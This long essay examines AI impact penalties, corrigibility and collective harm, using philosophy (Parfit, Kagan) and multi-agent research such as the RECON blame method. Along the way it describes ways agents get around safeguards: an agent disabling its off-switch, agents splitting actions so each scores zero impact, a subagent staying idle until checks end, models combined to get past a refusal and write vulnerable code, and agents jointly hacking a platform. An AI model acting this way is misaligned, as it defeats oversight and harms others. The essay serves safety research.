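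Turner largely agreed with this diagnosis and wondered whether some design would remove an agent's incentive to restrict itself. Others objected that a penalty based on the agent's own task no longer protects vases or anything else unrelated to that task. Turner later estimated a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists. He has also warned against treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. Armstrong's constructions concern an agent that maximises its score, and a trained system might never look for them.

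### Many small steps

The ten-turn construction spreads an action over time instead of across agents. Whether this helps an agent depends on how the designers combine the penalties for separate steps.

Suppose a rule forbids any step that raises the builder's ability by more than 0.1. In the first grid, walking from eight turns away to one turn away raises it from 0.43 to 0.90. The increases grow from 0.048 on the first step to 0.09 on the last, so the rule allows every step. Adding up the steps gives the full increase of 0.47. In a world that stays still when the agent does nothing, the sum of the separate changes can't be smaller than the overall change, so adding them up always works. Attainable utility preservation adds up the steps because the agent subtracts a penalty from its score at each one.

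The inaction baseline penalizes the walk differently. Each turn, it compares the builder's ability with the original 0.43, so the penalties over the seven steps add up to 1.68, and the builder incurs another 0.47 for every turn it stays beside the button. This penalizes gradual change heavily, but has the drawback of the offsetting described in the first section.

Adding up the steps doesn't help if each step counts as zero, as in the ten-turn construction. Turner and colleagues' own paper has a milder case, in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only test goal is to stay on. With γ = 0.996, its ability to stay on is 250 if it disables the switch at the first step and 249 if it does nothing, because it could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the real choice is between staying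 on indefinitely and shutting down almost at once. In the experiments, the version of the agent that looked only one step ahead did disable the switch.

This case is like the safe that opens with either of two keys, except that the backup is a second moment in time instead of a second agent. Simulating a longer period of doing nothing removes the backup, because the comparison then extends to the shutdown.

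Summing can also fail because the agent keeps earning new rewards. Suppose it gains 1 point a day for its task, and each day's work has an impact of 0.05. At μ = 10 it scores 0.5 a day, so it has reason to continue, and after 1,000 days the total impact is 50. A ceiling on each day's reward doesn't prevent this. But if a ceiling of 1 applies to the reward for the whole task, the agent will never accept a total impact above 0.1.

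### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts μ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical procedures that can keep errors close to a chosen rate. Designers no longer have to guess a safe μ in advance, and they get a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The number of bad outcomes still grows with the number of actions. At a rate of 1 per cent, 100 actions lead to one bad outcome on average, and 10,000 lead to 100.

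Two other recent papers deal directly with agents that create agents. Both concern corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a way to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent can freely refuse corrections, so it has no reason to try to prevent them. Its new goal gives each action the reward it would have received if the agent had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. To extend this to subagents, Hudson subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible or that would itself create such agents. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one.

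Hudson proves that this works if the designers already know which actions create such agents. The paper leaves a full definition of those actions for later and suggests that "training a neural network on an incorrigible goal" could serve as an approximate definition. Armstrong illustrated the difficulty of defining such actions with the boulder. Hudson also notes that an agent that accepts correction can do great damage before anyone asks it to stop, and recommends combining the method with incentives for caution such as Turner's.

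*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes an impact penalty. The agent has five goals, in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. The agent can create subagents, and the paper's definition of corrigibility requires all of them to be corrigible too.

The paper defines the action of creating a subagent so that the new agent inherits all five goals, but it doesn't prove that an agent with these goals would choose to create only corrigible subagents. The main theorem limits the probability that the original agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step when its learned goals and its planning are slightly wrong. The theorem doesn't limit the combined impact of the original agent and its subagents, even if each has a low impact by its own measure.

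Nayebi describes the impact penalty as an extension of attainable utility preservation, but the formula is closer to a measure of the state of the world. It takes several functions of the state, such as whether the off-switch works, and averages the changes in their expected values over one step. The state includes a list of all active subagents, so designers could choose a function that registers each new subagent, though the theorem doesn't require them to.

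The theorem's conditions are also very demanding, because each priority has to outweigh everything that could happen in later rounds. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist only if γ is below a bound of at most 1/3, and otherwise proposes limiting the size of rewards. The paper's definitions seem to require a γ below 1/9, because the smallest safety margin is at most α₄, the weight on low impact, and has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is more than 4α₄. With γ = 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1 per cent of an immediate one, so the agent would have little reason to build a subagent.

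Another part of the theorem deals with gradual loss of control. A meter runs from 0 (people have full control) to 1 (they have none), and no action may raise its expected value more than doing nothing would. This rules out a long series of small, predictable losses. But the meter also moves at random, and the theorem caps the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds at exp(−λ²/2T). This is a weak limit, since it is 96 per cent for a level of 0.9 and ten rounds.

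Inheritance also fails if someone alters a subagent's goals after its creation. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent programmed to stay idle until the check ends would pass.

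## Many effects too small to count

Small impacts can also add up when no agent builds another or plans for the others' help. In the best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand human torturers. Each has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

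Parfit concludes that these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method. In his view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

He argues for the same principle from a case in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference given what the other does. The case has the same structure as the safe that opens with either key. A stand-alone test identifies both gunmen, since each would have killed the victim alone, but it doesn't identify the torturers. If the measured variable is pain that a victim can notice, each torturer scores 0 on both the stand-alone test and the leave-one-out test.

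### Does some act cross a threshold?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that no such case is possible because some act must make a real difference. He adds that people who don't know which act it is should allow for the chance that it is theirs.

His main example is a butcher who orders a crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected harm of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the second order by staying away, but if 67 do, none of them could have prevented an order alone. A shopper who has no idea of the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when it is a multiple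 of 25 and each purchase makes a difference.

Kagan treats torture in the same way. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" will say no when all thousand switches are off and yes when they are all on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, the answer could never change, so at least two neighbouring settings must feel different. The difference may be slight. For example, the victim might report mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times in a hundred at the next.

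Julia Nefsky published a reply to Kagan in the same year. According to *Re-defining Sustainability*, which introduces Howard Nye's defence of Kagan's kind of reasoning, her objection is that expected consequences can't explain our reasons to avoid an act if there is no precise fact about whether its outcome is harmful. There may be no exact number of switches at which discomfort becomes a harm. In that case no torturer crosses that threshold, and there is no probability of crossing it to multiply by the harm.

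The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist side. It argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is about the same in both cases. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false.

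The dispute about vagueness matters less for an impact penalty, because designers have to give its variables exact values. But even if Kagan's argument is correct, it wouldn't stop an AI under such a penalty. He argues that a shopper shouldn't buy a chicken because the expected harm is greater than the pleasure of eating it. An AI with μ = 10, however, accepts any expected impact below 0.1 for a task worth 1 point. Suppose each of a thousand AIs has a one in a thousand chance of triggering a disaster with an impact of 1. Each has an expected impact of 0.001, so it loses 0.01 points and scores 0.99, and they all go ahead.

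### A hundred AIs and a 1 per cent chance

The joint risk that Armstrong and Levinstein concede can arise without a threshold. Suppose each of 100 AIs independently adds a 1 per cent chance of a blackout. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a blackout is about 63 per cent. Parfit gives a similar warning about nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million risks. With many reactors, each with many parts, the engineers will soon have run such a risk a million times, which also makes a catastrophe about 63 per cent likely.

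| Number of AIs | Chance of a blackout | Stand-alone impact, each | Leave-one-out impact, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

Each AI's leave-one-out impact falls as the blackout becomes more likely, because the others will probably cause it anyway. An AI that measured its impact this way would become less careful as the number of other AIs grew.

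Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy of indifference corrects this by keeping each AI's measured impact at 0.01 however many others there are. It also removes the motive to combine, as it did for Alice and Bob, but it doesn't limit the AIs' total impact. At μ = 10, each AI loses only 0.1 points for an impact of 0.01, whether there is one AI or 300.

Designers could limit the sum by giving each AI a smaller allowance. The chance that at least one of several AIs causes a blackout is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total for 100 AIs below 0.1, the designers can hold each one below 0.001 by setting μ to 1,000. But they would need to know in advance how many AIs there will be, and they would lose much useful work. In the asteroid case, for example, Alice would score only 0.001 for giving her coordinate.

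Indifference can also hide an impact that a leave-one-out test would detect. Suppose a reservoir overflows when it receives its hundredth unit of water, and each AI releases one unit into it. If 99 units of rain have already fallen, an AI sees that its unit will cause a flood and doesn't release it. If the 99 units came from other AIs instead, an indifferent AI plans as though the reservoir were empty and causes the flood.

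Parfit came to think that it shouldn't matter whether other people or natural events cause the rest of the harm. *What We Together Do*, his unfinished draft from 1988, imagines a torturer's nephew who visits on a day when the other torturers are away. The machines are already half primed, and the nephew may press the button once. His uncle tells him that lightning primed them, but other torturers might equally have done it. The effect on the victims is the same in both cases, and Parfit argues that the moral objection is too. An AI indifferent to other AIs would take the priming into account if lightning caused it, but ignore it if other torturers did.

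Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their remedy has limits. They warn that repeated patching of an idea ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", rather than when it is safe.

### Ten tugs

At least one of the individual tests detects the gunmen and the AI that fills the reservoir. Neither detects anything in the following case.

Ten tugs, each controlled by its own AI, push an asteroid heading for Earth. Each tug shifts the asteroid's path by 1,000 km, and the asteroid will miss if the total shift is at least 8,000 km. The only measured variable is whether the asteroid hits.

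| Test | Shifts compared | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 1,000 km with 0 km | 0 for each tug |
| Leave-one-out | 10,000 km with 9,000 km | 0 for each tug |
| Group | 10,000 km with 0 km | 1 for all ten |

A single tug acting alone changes nothing, and neither does removing one of the ten, but all ten together save the Earth. Each tug scores the full point for its task whatever the value of μ. Alice and Bob do worse because their impacts are small only on the stand-alone test. But ten tugs could push a harmless asteroid onto a collision course in the same way, and each would pass both tests.

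The leave-one-out test fails because there are two spare tugs. With exactly eight, removing any one would let the asteroid hit, and each tug's impact would be 1. Designers usually want spare capacity, since machines break down. Suppose each tug fails independently 5 per cent of the time. A given tug then changes the outcome only if exactly seven of the other nine work, which has a probability of about 0.06. At a 1 per cent failure rate, the probability is about 0.003. Making the tugs more reliable therefore reduces each one's measured impact.

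Kagan's averaging would work if nobody knew how large a shift was needed. Suppose the required shift is equally likely to be any multiple of 1,000 km up to 10,000 km. One tug alone then has a 1 in 10 chance of being enough, and the tenth tug has a 1 in 10 chance of completing the shift. Both individual tests give each tug an impact of 0.1, and the ten impacts add up to the group's impact of 1.

Once the tugs know that 8,000 km is enough, both scores drop to 0. Kagan accepts the same result for a shopper who learns that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. Her purchase has no expected harm, so his argument no longer gives her a reason to refrain. He considers such cases rare, but *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues that the appeal to expected consequences also fails more generally. Cases like the shopper's may be more common for AIs, because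 a capable AI can predict totals and thresholds far better than a shopper can and will more often know that its own contribution makes no difference.

### Measuring the path instead of the collision

The designers could measure the asteroid's path instead of whether it hits. Each tug then changes the measurement by 1,000 km on both individual tests, and the changes add up to the full 10,000 km. Parfit draws a similar distinction in the 1988 draft. When people pour pints of water into a cart for thirsty men, each pint adds the same amount until the cart is full, and any further pint overflows.

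But the coarse-grained penalty from the first section compares the probabilities of cells rather than adding up kilometres. Armstrong and Levinstein say only that continuous variables will need "a sensible binning", or division into ranges. Suppose the tugs can predict the path exactly. If each range is 500 km wide, a single tug always moves the asteroid into a different range. Its impact is 1, so at μ = 10 it would score −9 by acting, and it does nothing. If each range is 100,000 km wide, all ten tugs together may leave the asteroid in the range where it started, so even the group's impact can be 0.

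A penalty proportional to distance would avoid both problems. The designers would have to choose the quantities whose small changes matter and decide how heavily to penalize each unit of change. They can do this for an asteroid they already know about, but it is harder for side effects they haven't foreseen.

### Sharing out the joint effect

The Shapley value gives each tug a share of the group's effect. It is the average difference a tug makes when it joins, taken over every order in which the ten tugs could join. Only the eighth tug to join makes any difference, because it raises the shift from 7,000 km to 8,000 km. Each tug comes eighth in one tenth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is one tenth.

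The Shapley values of a group's members always add up to the group's whole effect. For the 100 AIs that each add a 1 per cent chance of a blackout, each Shapley value is about 0.0063, which is between the leave-one-out impact of 0.0037 and the stand-alone impact of 0.01. The hundred values add up to the total increase of 63 percentage points.

A penalty based on these shares can still be too weak. With ten tugs and μ = 10, each tug loses 1 point for its share, exactly what it gains from its task. With eight tugs, each has a one-eighth share and scores −0.25, so they would do better by staying idle. With twenty, each has a one-twentieth share and scores 0.5. The result is the same in all three cases, but adding tugs makes it worthwhile for each of them, because the total penalty stays at 10 points while the total reward grows by 1 with every tug. An agent could therefore reduce its own penalty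 by building spare tugs. To prevent this, the designers could cap the tugs' combined reward at 1 point. Twenty tugs would then gain 0.05 points each and lose 0.5.

Equal shares are also a poor guide to whether an agent should join in. Parfit shows this with an example in which a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise the lift. In one version, four people are already willing to do this, and a fifth can either join them or save ten people elsewhere. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the ten people elsewhere die needlessly.

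In another version, only four rescuers are available, and one of them could save 50 other people instead. If that rescuer leaves, all hundred miners die, but counting by shares credits the rescuer with only 25 of them, which makes saving the 50 look better. Kagan also rejects counting by shares, because belonging to a group that brings about a bad result doesn't imply that a person's own act had any result at all.

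In the 1988 draft, Parfit accepts shares only when an extra act has the same effect as the average act. That is true of pints in a cart with room to spare, but not of the tugs. The average effect per tug is 0.1 when there are ten, but an extra tug makes a difference of 1 if it is the eighth and 0 otherwise. Once someone has measured the effect of the whole group, they can use the Shapley value to divide a penalty, but not to work out what one tug's choice will change.

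### Who belongs to the group?

Only the group test directly measures the full effect of the ten tugs. The designers can't apply it unless they know which agents belong to the group.

In 1984 Parfit proposed that the group responsible for a harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. The word "smallest" is meant to exclude bystanders. If a poisoner and Fred Astaire had both acted differently, the poisoner's victim would have lived, but this doesn't make Astaire a party to the murder.

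The rule gives no single answer when a group has spare members. The asteroid hits if any three of the ten tugs stay idle, so the smallest group that could have changed the result has three members. There are 120 such groups, and there is no reason to choose one over another. Parfit noticed the problem in a version of the mine rescue in which five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough.

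Nefsky asks in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* why a person whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the group. She notes that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his rules for membership exclude the acts he wanted them to include. By 1988 he had given up the approach and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He then held that only people whose acts have real effects, however tiny, can belong to the group, so the explanation again depends on the effects of single acts.

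This does not help with the tugs, because no single tug affects whether the asteroid hits. Parfit's revised view is that the two gunmen act wrongly together although neither acts wrongly individually, at least in terms of results. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he intended. An impact penalty can't assign blame that way, because it measures results and not intentions.

In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. This fits the tugs well, since each helps push the asteroid. A designer would still need a way to quantify that help.

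Leaving some members off the list can change the result. Suppose the designers know about only seven of the ten tugs. If they assume that no others exist, they compare a shift of 7,000 km with none and find an impact of 0. If they correctly predict the other three pushes without knowing where they come from, they compare 10,000 km with 3,000 km and find an impact of 1. But if they list only two tugs, they find an impact of 0 even with correct predictions, because the other eight can deflect the asteroid without them.

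### A joint baseline

A group test also needs a baseline in which no member of the group runs. A single switch for all ten tugs provides a better one than ten separate start signals. If each signal fails once in a thousand times, the probability that all ten fail together by chance is 1 in 10 to the power of 30. Sabotage or a power cut would be a far more likely explanation, so the AIs would compare the real world with one in which something else had gone badly wrong.

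AIs that start in different years can't share a switch. Their joint baseline is a world in which none of them ever ran. That world becomes harder to estimate as time passes, because people who had no such AIs for twenty years would probably have built something else.

Even with a complete list and a good baseline, the designers can't simply subtract the group's impact from each tug's score. Suppose nine tugs are pushing. The asteroid will miss whether or not the tenth joins them, so the group's impact is 1 either way. At μ = 10, the tenth tug scores 1 − 10 = −9 if it pushes and 0 − 10 = −10 if it doesn't. It therefore pushes, and so does every other tug. In his 1988 draft, Parfit compares agents in this position to people in a flat valley who can reach higher ground only by moving together.

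For the group test to have any effect, someone has to apply it to the joint plan before the tugs start, or penalise only the tugs that push. Under the second rule, up to seven tugs can push without a penalty, because their joint impact is 0. An eighth tug would score −9 if it joined them and 0 if it stayed idle, so it stays idle. This prevents ten tugs from steering a harmless asteroid into the Earth. It also prevents them from deflecting an asteroid that is already on its way, because seven tugs push it only 7,000 km and it still hits.

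## Warehouse robots that do harm only together

A warehouse robot carrying a large shelf can pass through a narrow corridor without troubling anybody, but several at once block it for the people who work there. Rustagi and Saisubramanian study how individually harmless plans can combine to cause such problems in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024). Their method assesses the side effects of the robots' joint plan and divides the blame among the robots, so that each can change its own plan. They presented a later version, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2025), at a robotics conference in Atlanta.

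They assume that a robot acting alone causes negligible side effects or none. They also assume that no robot's movements or task rewards depend on the other robots, so robots can block a corridor for people but never for each other. This is unrealistic, but it lets each robot plan its task as if it were the only one in the warehouse.

### Plan, score, divide, replan

Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects. A central monitor then estimates the penalty for what the robots would do together. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance the designers chose, a second central program divides the penalty among the robots according to how much each is to blame. Each robot then plans again, giving first priority to its task and second priority to reducing its share of the penalty.

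The robots never have to search through joint plans, which would quickly become impossible as robots were added. Each robot in the simulated warehouse has five possible actions at each step (four moves, and picking up or dropping a shelf), so 25 robots have 5^25, or about 300 quadrillion, combinations of actions at each step.

Ranking the two goals replaces the factor μ in U = u − μR. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for finishing its task and loses 1 point for each step. If a route around the corridor is as short as the route through it, the robot goes around. If the detour is two steps longer, the robot uses the corridor however large the side-effect penalty is, unless the designers have allowed some slack. Slack is the loss on the task that they will accept in return for fewer side effects.

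No penalty outweighs the task, so the robots never withhold useful work, unlike the single AI, which withheld the asteroid's coordinates. But the penalty also can't stop a robot from causing a disaster if its task requires one. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

### Dividing the blame

To calculate a robot's blame in a given situation, the central program hypothetically changes only the things that the robot controls and that matter to the side effect. In the warehouse, it changes the robot's load but not its position. It includes only situations that the robots could have reached from their starting state.

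Let J be the joint penalty in the actual situation, J_max the largest joint penalty possible in any situation, and J_i the smallest that robot i could have achieved by such a change. The program first computes

b_i = ½ (J_max + J − J_i)

for each robot, and then divides J in proportion:

B_i = J × b_i / (sum of b over all the robots).

The full formula also contains a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

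Suppose two robots cause a joint penalty of 10, which is also the maximum. If either could have removed the whole penalty by carrying something else, J_i is 0 for both. Each then has b = ½ (10 + 10 − 0) = 10, so each gets a penalty of 5. If only the first had an alternative load, J_i is 0 for the first and 10 for the second. The values of b are then 10 and 5, so the first robot gets about 6.7 of the penalty and the second about 3.3.

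The formula still divides the penalty when no robot could have reduced it alone. Suppose three robots are in the corridor, where one is harmless by itself but any two block it. If one robot's load changes, the other two still block the corridor. J_i is 10 for all three, so each has b = 5 and gets a third of the penalty. A leave-one-out rule would penalize each robot by J − J_i, which is zero for all three.

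| Who could have removed the penalty of 10 alone? | Blame formula | Leave-one-out rule |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two robots | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| Only the first of two | 6.7 and 3.3 | 10 and 0 |
| None of three | 3.3 each | 0 each |

The shares always add up to J, as Shapley values would. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject Shapley values because they take too long to compute. The calculation requires the penalty for every possible group of robots, and 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups.

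The third row is the same kind of case as the ten tugs pushing an asteroid, where both individual tests failed. The blame formula handles it because b_i can't fall below half of J_max, even for a robot that couldn't have changed anything. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rescale the blame this way to keep it between zero and the joint penalty. They don't present it as a solution for groups with spare members.

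The same minimum puts blame on bystanders. Suppose 25 robots are at work, two of them block a corridor, and either could have cleared it. With J = J_max = 10, the two blockers have b = 10 and the other 23 robots have b = 5. Each blocker gets a share of about 0.74 and each bystander about 0.37. The bystanders together receive 85 per cent of the penalty, so each has a reason to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. The two blockers still have the largest shares, which helps when only the most-blamed robots change their plans, as in most of the experiments.

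Blame is also split almost equally when the joint penalty is small, even if only one robot could have removed that penalty. For example, with two robots, a J of 1 and a J_max of 10, the robot that could have removed the penalty gets a share of 0.52 and the other gets 0.48.

Once a robot has its share, the penalty depends only on the robot's own state, such as being in the corridor with a large shelf, and applies whether or not other robots are there. In the asteroid case, Alice plans as if Bob were absent. A warehouse robot instead plans as if the others were still following the plans that caused the harm, so it may avoid a corridor that is now empty. That assumption is the safer mistake for avoiding side effects, but it would make Alice withhold her coordinate.

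### The simulations

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method, RECON, in three simulated settings. In each, a robot gets 100 points for finishing its task. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and when a move fails, the robot slides to a neighbouring square.

| Setting | Grid | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | 20 × 20 | Collect chemical samples and deliver them for analysis | Robots carrying samples damage coral |
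| Kitchen | 15 × 15 | Cook and deliver soup, or clean | Food passes too close to garbage bins |
| Warehouse | 15 × 15 | Take shelves to a counter and return them | Robots with shelves obstruct people in narrow corridors |

Each setting had five versions, with the coral, bins or corridors in different places. The tolerance was zero, so any joint penalty led to blame.

They compared RECON with robots that kept their original plans and with two other ways of assigning penalties. One was an adapted leave-one-out rule, called the difference reward in this field. The other was a "considerate" reward, adapted from a 2022 method by Parand Alamdari and colleagues, which combines a robot's task reward with a weighted term for the other robots' blame.

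They also tested two extended versions of RECON. The basic version penalizes only situations that the original plans produced, so robots that replan may leave one corridor and block another where they have no penalty. The extended versions learn from the first round of blame to predict penalties for situations that the robots have not yet met. One of them also learns from the imagined alternatives. In the warehouse, the predictions use the size of a robot's shelf, the stage of its delivery and whether it is in a corridor, but not the number of other robots there.

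In the first experiment, 25 robots worked in each setting, and between 10 and 100 per cent of them replanned, starting with the most blamed. On the seabed and in the warehouse, RECON's joint penalty fell until half the robots had replanned and then levelled off. In the kitchen it fell steadily. The adapted leave-one-out rule did somewhat better than the original plans on the seabed, but no better in the other two settings.

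The second experiment used 10 to 100 robots, half of which replanned. The extended versions of RECON had the lowest penalties. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The considerate reward was fastest, because it requires a new plan for only one robot and treats the others as part of the environment.

When all the robots replanned, the penalties fell by a further 60 per cent or more. This is hard to reconcile with the levelling off at one half in two of the three settings. Some side effects remained even when all the robots replanned, because the robots avoided side effects only when doing so did not worsen their results on their tasks.

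Rustagi (2025) says in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a summary of his doctoral work, that the method also outperformed the alternatives on real robots. The project page for *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* describes a trial in which mobile robots carried boxes of different sizes to their destinations, with a penalty when "either or both robots" took a box over marked spots.

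### Was the harm really joint?

Either robot in that trial could incur a penalty on its own, so the trial did not isolate harm that robots do only together. The kitchen has a similar problem, because being near a garbage bin harms food whether one robot or several carry it there.

The penalty formula in the simulations raises the same doubt. For N robots in the same harmful condition, such as carrying a large shelf in a corridor, the penalty is

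β log(αN + 1),

where β sets how serious the condition is and α how quickly the penalty rises with the number of robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithm because an eleventh robot in a corridor makes little difference once ten are blocking it. But the first robot then adds the most. With α and β equal to 1 and natural logarithms, one robot has a penalty of 0.69 and two have 1.10, which is less than twice as much.

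This is true for any positive α. The penalty for N robots together is never larger than the sum of their individual penalties. A small α can make a single robot's penalty negligible compared with the penalty for 25, but the harm still adds up gradually. It doesn't appear suddenly when a second robot arrives, as it would if one shelf left room to pass and two did not. The formula includes a penalty for a single robot, so unless the simulations left it out, they tested many small harms adding up, not a harm that requires more than one robot.

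The formula also rules out the case in which leave-one-out rules fail, because every robot that stops contributing lowers the logarithm at least slightly. The size of the reduction hardly matters, because the task comes first and the penalty second. A robot choosing between two equally good routes will avoid a penalty of 0.04 as readily as one of 4. A leave-one-out rule should therefore have worked quite well in these simulations.

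The leave-one-out test probably failed because of how Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted it. From the actual joint penalty, they subtract the largest penalty that the robot's alternatives could have produced, which they describe as an aggressive way to assign blame. Suppose the joint penalty is 10 if a robot carries a large shelf, 6 if it carries a small one and 0 if it carries nothing. A robot with a large shelf should get a blame of 10, since it could have removed the whole penalty by carrying nothing. Under the adapted rule as written, it gets 10 − 6 = 4. A robot with a small shelf gets 6 − 10 = −4, which in effect rewards it for being in the corridor. RECON's advantage over this rule is therefore weak evidence that it would beat a properly built leave-one-out test.

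### The monitor has to know what is bad

RECON depends on a monitor that can already recognise harmful combinations. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume the monitor has a model of the side effects and their penalties, either supplied by the designers or learned from human feedback. They also say people often discover joint side effects only after the robots have started work. In that case, somebody has to find the corridor blocked before the monitor can learn to penalise blocking it.

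An impact penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary. RECON requires such a list again and extends it to combinations of actions, which far outnumber single actions. The monitor could instead give the blame formula a general measure of impact, such as the coarse-grained one. The robots would still do their tasks, because tasks take priority over the penalty, which would only affect the choice between equally good plans.

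Later work has focused on other parts of the problem. Rustagi's doctoral summary treats the risk of a side effect as a context, a set of conditions that determines which goals matter most. It leaves open what robots should do when contexts change over time and are only partly observable, or when robots in different contexts obstruct each other's tasks.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the Shapley value to trace how one agent's action affects an outcome through the later behaviour of other agents. They tested the method in a grid world with agents assisted by language models and in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The method could help people explain an accident among robots that react to one another, whereas RECON assumes that its robots do not. Someone would still have to choose which outcome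 to explain.

### Groups of AI agents

Most tests of AI systems examine one system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests miss harms that arise between systems. It distinguishes agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that cooperate when people want them to compete. The warehouse robots don't fit easily into any of these groups, because each one completes its task and none has a reason to take the corridor into account.

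A closer match is what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, in which harmless systems combine into something with new abilities or goals. One hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they gradually shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no group of advanced AI agents that had shown obviously risky collective agency.

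They do cite a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that measured how separate systems can become dangerous in combination. A capable language model refused harmful requests, while a weaker one would comply but lacked the skill. Working alone, the models produced deliberately vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, but the success rate was 43 per cent when the experimenters divided the task between them. Each model did little harm when tested alone, yet removing either from the pair would have lowered the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. The experiment has the same structure as the asteroid case, except that the task was divided for a harmful purpose and a person, not the AIs, made the plan.

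Advanced agents from OpenAI have since worked together on a real attack, hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue mathematically for the general point that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They call an agent unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class. Alice and Bob's masked messages could be an example if their XOR were a dangerous program.

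Checking the whole group doesn't give certainty either. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that runs a harmless program and then runs a dangerous one only if the first finishes. To predict whether this agent is safe, a checker would have to know whether the first program ever finishes, which is the same undecidable question as in Nayebi's proof about altered subagents. With limits on memory and running time, a checker can always find the answer, but doing so can take impractically long. Their result concerns perfect prediction for every possible agent, so designers can still find many unsafe combinations by trying them.

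*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together in a controlled environment, in the arrangement that people will actually use, and letting them interact over many rounds. Asking each agent questions is not enough, because some failures take time to develop and spread. If someone is watching the corridor, such a test could reveal a blockage that nobody had thought to put on a list.

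Few researchers seem to have worked on the problem across fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics. Only six of them raise the point that a collection of individually safe systems isn't necessarily safe, which makes it the rarest theme in the review.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat several agents as one, and contrasts a well-organised team with individuals who each follow their own course. This distinction could help people identify agents that are working together. It wouldn't be enough for the warehouse, where the robots block the corridor even though they are separate individuals by any reasonable standard.

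There also isn't always a central body that could run the test. *Worse Together* (2026) studies teams in which each person has a separate AI agent, and finds that the separation can itself cause coordination problems. Such agents already share resources such as computing clusters and the queues programmers use to merge their code. The paper notes that a solution like appointing a team lead isn't always available when a system of agents forms on its own. RECON needs more central control than a team lead would provide, because its central programs must see all the plans and be able to change every robot's penalties.

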